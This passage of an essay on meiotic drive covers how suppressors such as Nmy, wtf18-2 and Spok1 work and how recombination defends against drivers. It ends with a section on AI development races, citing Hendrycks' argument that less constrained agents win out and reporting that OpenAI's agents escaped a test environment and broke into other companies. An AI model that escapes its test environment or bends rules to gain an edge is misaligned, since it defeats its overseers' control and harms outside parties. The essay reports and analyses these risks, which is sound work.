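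Differences in the DNA around the target can also slow a drive, and wild insects vary more than laboratory strains, which are fairly uniform. Larracuente and colleagues describe an experiment in the mosquito *Culex quinquefasciatus* in which copying fell by about half when the drive's flanking sequences differed from the mosquito's by about 9 per cent.

Unlinked suppressors have played little part so far, as one would expect from a slower process. Presgraves and colleagues predict that they will evolve if an engineered drive spreads and reduces its carriers' fitness. Cells could use small RNAs to silence either the drive or its payload, the added gene meant to change the insect. The two cases should differ as Veller's model does from Scott and West's. An unlinked gene that silenced only the drive would spread slowly, whereas one that silenced a harmful payload could spread even after the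 drive had reached every insect in the population.

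## Can a suppressor serve itself?

Some suppressors gain an inheritance advantage. The unlinked suppressors in the models so far do not, and spread only by ending up in fitter organisms. A real suppressor's advantage depends on which sperm or spores it protects. If it silences a killer throughout the testis, sperm survive whether or not they carry the suppressor. If it protects only the spores that inherit it, unprotected spores die and more than half of the survivors carry it. A suppressor on the chromosome that competes with the driver recovers the transmission that chromosome was losing.

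### Protection for every sperm

*Nmy*, which silences the sex-ratio driver *Dox* in *Drosophila simulans*, protects Y-bearing sperm equally well whether or not they inherit it. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, mapped the gene and found that one working copy is enough, even though a male with one copy puts it into only half of his sperm.

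The likely reason is timing. Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, fluorescently labelled the Dox protein in males without *Nmy* and first saw it in cells about to begin meiosis. These cells still have both sets of chromosomes, so in a male with one copy of *Nmy* they all have the suppressor, and it can silence *Dox* before any sperm exist.

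How much *Nmy* benefits the male depends on temperature. Males raised at 18 °C without a working *Nmy* fathered up to 93 per cent daughters and made less than half as many functional sperm as ordinary males. Those raised at 25 °C fathered about 60 per cent daughters, and Tao and colleagues found no clear drop in their sperm numbers. That bias would require the loss of only a sixth of the sperm, which the counts could miss. *Nmy* therefore gives males raised in the cold many more offspring, while its benefit to males raised in the warmth probably comes mostly from restoring the sex ratio.

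A second suppressor, *Tmy*, silences other members of the *Dox* family. When Vedanayagam and colleagues deleted *Nmy* from a laboratory strain, about 90 per cent of the offspring at 18 °C were daughters. When they deleted *Tmy* from the same strain, the males were sterile at every temperature tested.

They then gave these males X chromosomes from wild strains that naturally lack some *Dox* genes. Males without *Nmy* fathered equal numbers of sons and daughters if their X lacked *Dox* and a close relative. Most males without *Tmy* became fertile if their X lacked *Dox* and a gene called *PDox2*. The flies evidently need the two suppressors only because of the drivers.

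Sterility is a strange effect for a driver, because a sterile male cannot pass the driver on. Vedanayagam and colleagues suspect that the genes that *Tmy* silences now damage other chromosomes as well as the Y. The genes may have become this harmful while silenced, when selection would not have acted on their effects on fertility.

### A poison and an antidote

Fission yeast has suppressors that work differently. Two yeast cells mate to form a cell with two sets of chromosomes, which goes through meiosis and produces four spores in a sac. In *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) studied *wtf13*, a driver in the *wtf* family of spore killers.

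The cell makes two different proteins from *wtf13* by reading it from two starting points. The shorter protein is a poison that spreads through the whole sac. The longer one is an antidote that concentrates in the spores that inherited the gene. According to Presgraves and colleagues, the antidote works by moving the poison into vacuoles, the cell's storage and disposal compartments.

Bravo Núñez and colleagues put one copy of *wtf13* into a closely related strain that had no defence against it. They found the gene in 97 per cent of the surviving spores. They also stained the spore sacs with a dye that enters only dead cells, and 86 per cent of 58 sacs had two living spores and two dead ones.

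Many *wtf* genes lack the second starting point and should make only the antidote. The laboratory strain has twelve of these and only four intact genes that could make both proteins. One of the twelve, *wtf18*, resembles *wtf13* but does not protect against it. But in some laboratory stocks, Bravo Núñez and colleagues found a different version, *wtf18-2*, which had arisen during a routine cross. Its last segment is identical to that of *wtf13*, probably because the cell copied DNA from *wtf13* into *wtf18*. This change made *wtf18-2* an effective antidote to *wtf13*.

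At first, *wtf18-2* looked like an ordinary suppressor. When a cell had *wtf13* on one chromosome and *wtf18-2* at the same position on the partner chromosome, fertility was normal and each gene went to half of the spores. But this cross could not show which spores the suppressor protected, because every spore inherited either *wtf13*, which makes its own antidote, or *wtf18-2*.

### Which spores survive?

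To find out, Bravo Núñez and colleagues made cells in which one chromosome carried both genes at their natural positions and its partner carried neither. Some spores inherited neither gene. These spores would survive if *wtf18-2* protected the whole sac, but most would die if it protected only the spores that inherited it.

They determined which of the two genes each of 406 surviving spores carried. Recombination separates the genes about 28 per cent of the time, so even without killing, spores with both genes or neither should outnumber those with just one. The expected numbers below use that rate. The third column also assumes that unprotected spores survive about 15 per cent as often as protected ones, as they did in cells with *wtf13* and no suppressor.

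| Genes in the spore | Expected if every spore is protected | Expected if only carriers of *wtf18-2* or *wtf13* are protected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 147 | 212 | 213 |
| Neither | 147 | 32 | 26 |
| *wtf13* only | 56 | 81 | 82 |
| *wtf18-2* only | 56 | 81 | 85 |

The recombination rate comes from the spores with *wtf13*, so the close match in those two rows proves little. The important row is the one for spores with neither gene, which were one-eighth as common as spores with both. The killing was about as severe as it would have been without a suppressor. Among spores with both genes or neither, 89 per cent had *wtf13*, compared with 87 per cent of all spores from cells without *wtf18-2*.

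The suppressor, *wtf18-2*, was in 73.4 per cent of the surviving spores, and the driver, *wtf13*, was in 72.7 per cent. The shares are almost equal because the poison kills only spores that have neither gene. The suppressor gains about as much from the poison as the driver does, although it makes none.

The effect was clearer in another cross, in which Bravo Núñez and colleagues altered *wtf13* to make the poison but not the antidote and paired it with the suppressor, *wtf18-2*. Of the surviving spores, 96 per cent inherited the suppressor. Without the poison, *wtf18-2* did not bias inheritance.

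### What a self-serving suppressor does to fertility

A suppressor like *wtf18-2* serves itself, because the way it suppresses the driver gives it a transmission advantage, but it still makes the organism more fertile. The table below shows how many of four spores survive, on average, when the cell has one copy of a driver that kills every unprotected spore and the suppressor is unlinked to it.

| Copies of the suppressor in the cell | Surviving spores with the suppressor | Surviving spores without it |
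|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| One, protecting every spore | 2 | 2 |
| One, protecting only its carriers | 2 | 1 |
| Two, of either type | 4 | 0 |

One copy of the self-serving suppressor raises the number of surviving spores from two to three, whereas one copy of the other type raises it to four. Either suppressor ends up in two living spores, but with the self-serving type, the competing ordinary allele at the same locus ends up in one instead of two.

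This hardly matters while the suppressor is rare, because nearly all copies of the ordinary allele are then in cells with no suppressor, where each copy reaches one surviving spore on average. Each copy of either type of suppressor reaches two, so both types spread at nearly the same rate.

The difference appears later, when the suppressor is common. Suppose the suppressor has reached 90 per cent of the alleles at its locus and mating is random. Nine in ten of the remaining ordinary alleles are then in cells with one copy of the suppressor. If the suppressor protects every spore, each of those ordinary alleles reaches two surviving spores, and the average for all ordinary alleles is 1.9. The suppressor averages two, an advantage of only about 5 per cent. If it protects only its carriers, ordinary alleles average one surviving spore, and its advantage is 100 per cent. Selection therefore removes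 the last ordinary alleles much faster when the suppressor protects only its carriers.

Competition among spores from the same sac would favour a self-serving suppressor from the start. If the survivors compete for the same food, so that a sac leaves the same number of descendants however many spores survive, the suppressor's share of the survivors matters more than how many there are. An unlinked suppressor that protects every spore is present in half of the survivors and gains nothing from the extra fertility, whereas a self-serving one is present in two-thirds.

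How much a self-serving suppressor helps the organism depends on its position in the genome. If it sits on the same chromosome as the driver and recombination never separates them, the two spores that lack the driver also lack the suppressor, and both die. The suppressor then has no effect on fertility or on the driver's inheritance. If it sits at the same position on the partner chromosome, as in the first cross with *wtf18-2*, every spore is protected and none dies. If it is unlinked to the driver, a quarter of the spores die.

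Bravo Núñez and colleagues propose that antidote genes multiply in nature after a driver copies itself elsewhere in the genome and the copy loses its poison. In the crosses they considered, losing the poison does not disadvantage the copy as long as the original is still in the cell to kill spores that lack the antidote. The antidote gene can then gain by copying itself again, because more spores will inherit at least one copy and survive. This could explain why the laboratory strain has three times as many antidote-like genes as possible drivers.

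The explanation is plausible, but it requires cells from different strains to mate, which fission yeast seems to do rarely. *wtf18-2* arose in a laboratory, so the experiments show that a self-serving suppressor can work, but not that one has spread in the wild or how common such suppressors are. The 2018 paper counted only four suppressor genes identified across all species: *Nmy*, *Tmy*, *wtf18-2*, and a fourth that was itself a killer.

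### A suppressor that also kills

The fourth gene is *Spok1*, from *Podospora*, a genus of moulds that normally produce four spores in a sac. Grognet, Lalucque and colleagues (2014), in *Genes That Bias Mendelian Segregation*, crossed a strain carrying *Spok1* with a strain carrying a related killer, *Spok2*. In 90 per cent of the sacs only two spores matured, and both carried *Spok1*. Half of the surviving spores also carried *Spok2*, the share expected if it did not kill.

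They then deleted *Spok1* and repeated the cross. Forty per cent of the sacs had only two spores, and all of the survivors they checked had *Spok2*. *Spok2* can therefore kill, but *Spok1* had been blocking it. The protection works only one way, because spores with *Spok2* still die if they lack *Spok1*.

The two percentages differ because the genes lie at different distances from their centromeres. A *Podospora* spore contains two nuclei, and a crossover between the killer and the centromere can put one nucleus with the killer into each spore, so all four spores survive. This rarely happens with *Spok1*, which is close to its centromere. When Grognet and colleagues moved either gene to a site next to another centromere, it killed in 99 per cent of sacs.

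*Spok1* blocks killing by *Spok2* but kills spores itself, and it reduces fertility more than *Spok2* does. A cross with *Spok2* alone leaves an average of 3.2 spores per sac, and a cross with both genes leaves 2.2.

*Spok1* also does not need *Spok2* to spread, since its own poison gives it an advantage in crosses with strains that cannot resist it. Grognet and colleagues found one strain that resists both killers without killing any spores itself. Selection could have favoured *Spok1*'s killing and resistance separately or together, and the crosses cannot show which came first. They also cannot show whether *Spok1* protects spores that do not inherit it against *Spok2*, because *Spok1* kills those spores anyway. Presgraves and colleagues describe *Spok* antidotes as staying inside the spores that carry the gene.

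Suppression need not lead to fair inheritance when resistance is coupled with killing. *Combinations of Spok genes create multiple meiotic drivers in Podospora* (Vogan, Ament-Velásquez and colleagues, 2019) reports that different strains carry different sets of *Spok* genes, which produce a hierarchy of killing within the population. Presgraves and colleagues conclude that a cross between strains with different sets always kills some spores.

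The genus also has a gene variant closer to *wtf18-2*. One strain that Grognet and colleagues tested has a version of *Spok2* that resists the ordinary *Spok2* but kills no spores when crossed with a strain that lacks *Spok2*. It could be a driver that has lost its poison, as the proposal for fission yeast would predict.

### Suppressors on the driver's rival

Suppression most benefits the partner chromosome, the driver's direct rival, as Veller's model showed for suppressors that arise beside the ordinary allele. Maize may have such a suppressor. The driver in maize is abnormal chromosome 10 (Ab10). When a plant with one copy is the mother, about 70 to 83 per cent of its offspring inherit Ab10.

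Ab10 carries large blocks of repeated DNA called knobs, and genes for kinesins, which are motor proteins. During the last stage of female meiosis, the kinesins pull the knobs quickly towards the ends of the dividing cell, one of which becomes the egg. One group of these genes is called *Kindr*. The possible suppressor is *pseudo-Kindr*, the cluster of six broken *Kindr* copies on some ordinary versions of chromosome 10. Small RNAs from this cluster may silence the working genes.

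An ordinary chromosome 10 competing with Ab10 reaches only 17 to 30 per cent of the offspring. If *pseudo-Kindr* silenced the drive completely, the ordinary chromosome would reach 50 per cent, or 1.7 to 2.9 times as many. This is an upper limit, since Presgraves and colleagues say only that the small RNAs may silence *Kindr*.

Suppression would do little for the fertility of the plant in which it happens. Ab10 kills no eggs, because each female meiosis produces one egg whichever chromosome ends up in it. Most of the harm falls on plants with two copies of Ab10, which make fewer seeds and less viable pollen. An unlinked gene therefore gains from *pseudo-Kindr* only indirectly, because fewer of its carriers' descendants have two copies of Ab10. Hall and Dawe (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, weigh these kinds of harm against Ab10's transmission advantage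 to predict how common Ab10 should be.

A Y chromosome competes directly with a driving X, so a Y that resists the drive also serves itself. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* (2014) tested such a Y by crossing flies for several generations to replace the Y of a driving *Drosophila simulans* line with one from a related species, *Drosophila sechellia*. The new Y removed almost all of the bias towards daughters. After eight generations of crossing, 49.9 per cent of 493 offspring were daughters, and after nine, 50.9 per cent of 577 were.

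Y chromosomes can resist drive in more than one way. The Y of *Drosophila melanogaster* silences *Stellate* with small RNAs. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that other Y chromosomes may escape by losing the repeated DNA that a driver attacks. Such a Y protects only itself, but it also restores male fertility because the sperm it protects would otherwise have died.

The most extreme form of resistance is to have no Y at all. In *Drosophila affinis*, the driving X causes the Y to be distributed incorrectly during meiosis, so some sperm end up with neither sex chromosome. These sperm produce males without a Y, which can be fertile in this species. When such males carry the driving X, they father too many sons instead of too many daughters. Presgraves and colleagues point out that the driver therefore keeps producing the Y-less males that resist it.

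A Y chromosome, unlike most unlinked genes, would gain from such an excess of sons. An earlier experiment had also found a slight excess of sons when a *sechellia* Y was paired with another *simulans* driver, Paris. The 2014 study, which used a different driver and a Y from a different *sechellia* line, did not.

### Does the suppressor need the driver?

The suppressors differ in who benefits, in what happens to fertility, and in whether the suppressor's advantage would last if the driver were lost.

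| Who benefits directly | Examples | Fertility of a parent with the driver | What the suppressor's advantage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the parent's sperm | *Nmy*, *Tmy* | Restored | The driver being active in other families |
| Only spores that carry the suppressor | *wtf18-2* | Partly restored by one unlinked copy and fully by two | The driver killing spores that lack the suppressor |
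| Only spores that carry the suppressor, which also kills the rest | *Spok1* | Can become worse | Nothing from the driver, since it makes its own poison |
| The driver's direct rival | *pseudo-Kindr*, resistant Y chromosomes | Restored if the driver kills sperm, little changed if it acts through the egg | The driver being paired with the rival |

*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* mapped an X-linked suppressor of Segregation Distorter that more than doubled male fertility. Protecting only the sperm that carry the suppressor would have raised fertility by about half, so this suppressor seems to belong in the first row.

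A suppressor can belong to more than one row over time or in different crosses. The small RNAs from the *Drosophila melanogaster* Y chromosome benefit the driver's rival and also the whole male, who would otherwise be sterile. *wtf18-2* is the driver's direct rival when it sits at the same position on the partner chromosome.

A self-serving suppressor depends on the driver most directly, since it gains only when spores die, but it doesn't keep the driver going. Without a suppressor, *wtf13* would reach all the surviving spores. One unlinked copy of a complete antidote cuts its share to two-thirds, and two copies cut it to half. The antidote spreads because unprotected spores die, and as it spreads, fewer spores are unprotected. Selection would not slow this down to preserve the killing, because any copy that protected its spore less well would leave fewer descendants.

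The suppressor loses its advantage when the killing ends. When *wtf13* was absent, *wtf18-2* had no detectable effect on fertility in its own strain but lowered fertility in the related test strain, so selection would remove it there if the driver disappeared. Bravo Núñez and colleagues do not know why the two strains differ, but the constructs they used in the test strain may be responsible.

*Nmy* loses its advantage in a similar way. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* (2007) found that males without a working *Dox* have normal sperm and a normal sex ratio, so *Dox* has no known use to the fly. Once *Nmy* has silenced *Dox*, little stops mutations from destroying it, and Vedanayagam and colleagues report that broken versions are fairly common in wild populations. A fly whose X has lost *Dox* doesn't need *Nmy* to control it.

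*Nmy* has started to decay too. Tao and colleagues found a version that had lost one of its two matching repeats and could no longer make the hairpin that silences *Dox*. It made up 6.1 per cent of the copies in one laboratory strain. They also found some chromosomes with no *Nmy* in a Massachusetts population.

If both genes can decay, some males will inherit an intact *Dox* without a working *Nmy*, and their offspring will again be biased towards daughters. That renews the selection for *Nmy*. The suppressor therefore does not need to keep the driver active, but it will probably stay common only while some active copies of the driver remain.

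## Why does the majority not become a faction of its own?

The genes that restrain drivers make up most of the genome, so if they ever gained together at the organism's expense, few genes would be left to restrain them. This does not seem to happen, mainly because chromosomes sort at random and swap segments in every generation. A gene that helps another to cheat therefore often ends up in different offspring and does not share the gain. Genes that do stay together can form lasting factions, such as Segregation Distorter.

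### Why helping a driver rarely pays

An enhancer is an allele that strengthens another gene's drive. In the running example, the driver makes up half of the alleles at its locus and reaches 52.5 per cent of a one-copy parent's offspring. Suppose an enhancer raises that percentage to 54, so the drive strength rises from δ = 0.05 to δ′ = 0.08.

An enhancer right beside the driver shares the extra transmission. Half of its copies are in organisms with one copy of the driver, where the stronger drive raises its transmission by 3 per cent of the normal rate, so the enhancer becomes about 1.5 per cent more common each generation. An unlinked enhancer still goes to half of the offspring, but more of those that inherit it also inherit the driver. It becomes about 0.08 per cent rarer each generation, for the same reason that an unlinked suppressor becomes more common.

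At distances in between, recombination keeps moving copies of the enhancer from the driver's chromosome, where they gain, to the ordinary chromosome, where they lose, and back again. Counting both groups of copies in the running example's model shows that a rare enhancer spreads only if

r < (δ′ − δ) / 2δ′

Here the limit is 0.03/0.16, or about 0.19.

| Recombination fraction between enhancer and driver | Change in a rare enhancer's frequency per generation |
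|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5% |
| 0.01 | +1.1% |
| 0.05 | +0.3% |
| 0.1 | +0.1% |
| 0.25 | −0.03% |
| 1/2 (unlinked) | −0.08% |

The limit is always below 1/2, so an unlinked enhancer cannot spread in this model, however much it strengthens the drive. This agrees with Hartl's finding that genes which strengthen a driver need tight linkage to it. Veller credits two 1976 studies, by Liberman and by Thomson and Feldman, with showing that selection can favour linked genes that distort inheritance. He therefore warns against taking his results to predict that drive is rarer in species with few chromosomes, because such species have more linked genes, which supply enhancers as well as suppressors.

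A larger alliance would be even harder to keep together. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. If we ignore crossing over, only about one egg in four million carries a complete set from a single grandparent. In a fruit fly, with four pairs, the figure is one in eight.

Genes unlinked to a driver get no share of its advantage unless the driver's machinery also carries them into the egg, as happens in maize. The motor proteins of the driving chromosome Ab10 also pull on knobs of repeated DNA on other chromosomes, and Haig (2010) notes in *Games in Tetrads* that those knobs then drive too. A knob elsewhere in the genome, and the genes close to it, can therefore gain from Ab10 without being linked to it.

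### Shuffling as a defence

Recombination can also break up the driver itself if, like Segregation Distorter, it consists of two linked genes. One locus has the killer allele, here called Killer, and the other has its target, which comes in two versions, here called Sensitive and Resistant.

Suppose that a male has Killer and Resistant on one chromosome and Sensitive without Killer on its partner, and that every sperm with Sensitive dies. Crossovers between the two loci put Killer beside Sensitive in some sperm, which die from their own poison. An equal number get Resistant without Killer, so they survive and their chromosomes are immune but do no killing. If r is the recombination fraction, a fraction 1 − r of the surviving sperm carry Killer and a fraction r carry Resistant alone. Killer therefore reaches 99 per cent of the offspring when r is 0.01, 80 per cent when r is 0.2, and only half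 when the loci are unlinked.

Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, argued that selection favours genes that increase crossing over because crossing over breaks up drivers. Such a gene spreads as an unlinked suppressor does, by ending up in fitter offspring. They offered this as a new explanation of what recombination is for, assuming that new drive systems keep arising.

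Defence against drive does not fully explain why recombination exists. Crossovers also hold paired chromosomes together until they separate, and most species need at least one crossover per pair for meiosis to work. Defence against drive is a more plausible explanation for how much extra crossing over occurs, and where.

Unlike an ordinary suppressor, more crossing over can hinder drivers that have not yet appeared. Veller notes that if drive arises regularly at different places in the genome, selection may favour general changes of this kind, including in how much inbreeding occurs and how meiosis works.

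The defence can fail if the driver's parts become locked together first. An inversion is a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. When an inverted chromosome pairs with an ordinary one, a crossover inside the flipped stretch usually produces damaged chromosomes, so healthy offspring inherit the stretch whole. Haig describes a race between unlinked genes that increase crossing over and inversions that prevent it. Once an inversion contains both Killer and Resistant, the two are inherited like a single gene.

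### When partners stay together

Segregation Distorter seems to have won that race. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* lists three known enhancers, *E(SD)*, *M(SD)* and *St(SD)*, found on particular versions of the driving chromosome. Removing any of them weakens the drive. The driving chromosomes have also often acquired inversions that keep the killer, the resistant target and the enhancers together.

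The inversion that keeps the faction's genes together also limits recombination, so harmful mutations can build up on the driving chromosome. A chromosome that recombines can replace a damaged segment with a sound one from its partner, but an inverted chromosome can do so only with another that has the same inversion. If 5 per cent of chromosomes carry the driver and mating is random, only one driving chromosome in twenty is paired with another. Even then, the two may have different inversions, since several versions circulate in the United States, and male fruit flies do not recombine at all. The mutations harm the flies that carry them, which helps keep the faction small.

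Some evening primroses have all-and-none inheritance, in which the whole genome forms two blocks, one passed on only through eggs and the other only through pollen. Úbeda and Haig think this may raise the risk of extinction. The egg block can accumulate genes that help female function slightly but harm male function badly, and the pollen block can accumulate genes with the reverse effects. Plants that fertilise themselves avoid this problem because each block depends on both functions in the same plant. That may be one reason the known cases are associated with self-fertilisation.

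### Shuffling in female meiosis

More crossing over does not weaken every driver. Chromosomes are copied before meiosis, so a female with one copy of a driver starts meiosis with two driver copies and two ordinary ones. If no crossover falls between the driver and its centromere, the first division puts both driver copies in one cell and both ordinary copies in the other. The driver can then gain only at that division, by getting its cell to become the egg. If a single crossover falls between the driver and its centromere, each cell gets one copy of each allele, and the driver can gain only at the second division.

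*Scrambling eggs* (Brandvain and Coop, 2011) models both kinds of driver. Let x be the probability that an odd number of crossovers occurs between the driver and the centromere. If the driver wins whenever it can, a first-division driver reaches 1 − x/2 of the eggs and a second-division driver reaches (1 + x)/2. When x is 1/4, the shares are 87.5 and 62.5 per cent. Unlinked genes therefore benefit from more crossing over near a first-division driver, such as the monkeyflower centromere, and less near a second-division driver, such as Ab10.

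The effect on the population can be large. Brandvain and Coop show that if a first-division driver acts in both sexes and kills embryos with two copies, it settles at a frequency of 1 − x. Raising x from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers that frequency from 75 to 65 per cent and the share of embryos that die from 56 to 42 per cent.

Linked genes have the opposite interest. Ab10 and a second-division driver in mice both increase crossing over between themselves and their centromeres, which gives them more opportunities to drive.

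Haig reached a different conclusion about unlinked genes, because in his model the harm depends on which spores are together. Spores are sisters if they separated at the second division. The unit of harm is what a spore loses when its parent has two copies of the driver. Suppose that in a one-copy parent, two sister spores with the driver lose 1 each, and two without it lose nothing, but if the sisters differ, the one with the driver gains 0.5 and the other loses 1.2.

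The average loss per spore is then 0.5 when sisters match and 0.35 when they differ. An unlinked gene is equally likely to be in any of these spores, so selection favours changes in crossing over that make sisters differ more often. But the driver benefits only when sisters differ, so these changes also help it spread. If the share of differing sisters rises from 75 to 80 per cent, the average loss in parents with one copy of the driver falls from 0.388 to 0.380, but the driver's frequency rises from 56 to 83 per cent and the average loss across the whole population rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

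Brandvain and Coop's model gives the opposite result because it assumes that the harm falls on organisms that carry the driver and that all the products of a meiosis are equally viable. They say the right model depends on how real drivers cause harm. Their assumption seems closer to the truth for Ab10, which harms mainly plants with two copies and kills no eggs.

Natural patterns of crossing over do not yet settle the question. In humans, mice, dogs and several fish, females have relatively more crossing over near centromeres than males do, even though crossovers there can cause errors in meiosis. Brandvain and Coop's model would explain this as a defence against first-division drivers, whereas Haig suggests that second-division drive may have shaped it. Haig concedes that the theory could explain any pattern if its users are free to assume where the drivers lie, so testing it requires data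 from actual drivers.

### The veil of ignorance

Recombination and fair inheritance give a gene little scope to favour particular partners or offspring, which is why meiosis is compared to a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism by arguing that an impartial observer, with an equal chance of being any member of a society, would prefer the society with the highest average well-being.

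Martens (2013) writes that in meiosis, an allele that does not "know" its share can gain only by raising the total number of eggs or sperm that its host produces. Okasha (2012) finds a biological counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem in this, and argues that it escapes Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that Harsanyi's numbers represent people's choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Biologists do not face that difficulty in the same form, since they can count offspring.

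The comparison with the veil of ignorance is imperfect. People behind the veil choose rules before they know their positions, whereas a gene chooses nothing, and selection acts on what actually happened to its copies. The argument that genes serve the organism also assumes fair inheritance. Drivers make inheritance unfair, so something else has to stop them.

A gene's position on the chromosome can also indicate which spores carry the rival allele. Each spore has one sister and two cousins, from which it separated at the first division. If x is the chance that its sister carries the rival allele, the chance that its sister carries the same allele is 1 − x, and the chance for each cousin is x/2. Near a centromere x is close to zero, so a spore's cousins almost certainly carry the rival allele and are the obvious target for a driver. The sister and each cousin are equally likely to carry the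 same allele, with a chance of one third, only when x is 2/3. Haig calculates that an allele is safest from this kind of attack at a locus where x is 2/3, because a driver there could do no better than attack a spore at random.

Even perfectly fair inheritance does not remove all conflict between genes. *The meaning of intragenomic conflict* (Gardner and Úbeda, 2017) classifies these conflicts by whether the genes differ in where they came from, where they are going, or what situation their carrier is in. Its examples compare an autosomal gene with an X-linked gene in the same male. Selection on each gene favours an action if its cost is small enough relative to its benefit. The limit depends on how likely the recipients are to share the gene or, in the example of an ornament, how likely the gene's carrier is to be male.

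| What differs | Action | Autosomal gene gains if C/B is below | X-linked gene gains if C/B is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Helping siblings who share only a mother | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Destination | Caring for daughters | 0.5 | 1 |
| Situation | Growing an ornament that is costly in both sexes and useful only in males | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Two autosomal genes that both follow Mendel's rule can also disagree if their activity depends on which parent they came from. In the sibling example, a gene from the mother gains if C/B is below 0.5, while a gene from the father never gains, because the siblings have different fathers. Gardner and Úbeda nevertheless think that ordinary autosomal genes, which make up most of the genome, have relatively little scope for conflict with one another. This gives the majority a common interest without any lasting alliance.

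### Is the majority's success true by definition?

The majority does not become a faction partly because Scott and West define the individual's interest as the majority interest in the genome. If 60 per cent of a genome gained from distorting a trait, that distortion would count as the organism's interest, and the other 40 per cent would be the cabal. This definition rules out a majority that exploits the organism, so their model cannot be used to show that one would not arise.

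Measuring the organism's interest independently, for example by how many offspring it leaves, avoids the circularity. Fair inheritance gives a reason to expect the majority's interest to match the organism's, since an ordinary autosomal gene that goes to half of the offspring usually becomes more common only when its carriers reproduce more. Whether the majority succeeds in suppressing a cabal is also a factual question. It depends on how much suppression reduces fitness and on how the cabal's size affects the supply of suppressor mutations. The driving X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* seems to have escaped suppression for a long time.

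Gardner and Úbeda define two genes as being in conflict if the same change in a trait raises the inclusive fitness of one and lowers that of the other. This definition doesn't mention the organism's interest. Inclusive fitness counts the reproduction of the carrier and its relatives, each weighted by how likely they are to share the gene. Gardner and Úbeda criticise definitions that treat harm to the organism as part of what makes a gene an outlaw, because these make the harm look like a trivial consequence of conflict.

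On their account, genes can conflict without harming the organism. In the sibling example, the mother's genes and the father's genes are equally numerous, so neither side is a majority. The average of their limits, 0.5 and 0, is 0.25, which is the organism's optimum. Harm arises when one side prevails and moves the trait away from that average, or when both sides escalate.

The choice between the two definitions matters little when the minority is small. If X-linked genes were 4 per cent of the genome, including them would raise the average limit for helping siblings only from 0.25 to 0.26. The choice matters most when the two sides are nearly equal, which is also where Scott and West's model predicts the most distortion.

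Neither definition refers to the good of the population. In the earlier example of a driving X, where each female had two children, an autosomal suppressor spreads and pushes the population from 400 males and 600 females towards 500 of each. With 500 females, the population would have 1,000 children instead of 1,200. The suppressor benefits its carriers but makes the population less productive, although with a much stronger driver it might save the population from running out of males.

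## Who in an AI race stands where an unlinked gene stands?

The public, and governments of countries without leading AI developers, come closest to the position of an unlinked gene. They bear much of the risk of a race and get little of the winner's gain. Most parties with real power over a race, such as investors, chip makers and the governments that host the leading developers, have some share in that gain. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because people have to organise before they can restrain anyone, whereas a suppressor allele can spread without any coordination.

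### Why developers race

AI racing means that developers or states cut safety to advance faster than their rivals, while much of the risk falls on others. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose two equal developers compete for profits of 10. They get 5 each if they move at the same speed, but if only one cuts safety, it gets 8 and its careful rival gets 2. Suppose also that each developer that cuts safety causes an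 expected harm of 20, of which each developer bears 1 and the rest of the world bears 18.

| Who cuts safety | Developer A | Developer B | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A | 7 | 1 | −18 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | −36 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by cutting safety and 5 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut safety and get 3, although each would get 5 if both were careful. A developer can therefore sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still race while no such limit exists.

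The example so far assumes that developers lose nothing by being careful. If care reduced each developer's payoff by 2.5, two careful developers would keep only 2.5 each, so they would rather race, even though care would spare the rest of the world a loss of 36. Together, they would give up at most 4 to prevent a total harm of 40. A driving gene is in a similar position, because it bears only part of the harm it does to the organism but gets all of the extra transmission.

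### Evolutionary accounts of AI competition

Writers who apply evolution to AI have mostly asked what traits AI systems will acquire, rather than who might restrain their makers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems meet the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expected companies and armies to adopt whichever agents worked best, and agents with weaker constraints to often win. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law".

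He applied similar reasoning to developers. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to those that do not, so developers cannot protect the world by being careful themselves. As evidence he cited the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data instead, and large language models acquired abilities that their makers had not planned and found only after release.

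AI became harder to understand as it became more capable, but this history is weak evidence that competition was the cause. A developer without rivals would probably have switched to learning from data too, because it works better.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. They add that domesticated animals are not always safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without supervision would be very dangerous. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its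 own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. The incident shows that developers' control over their systems is incomplete, although an escape is not reproduction.

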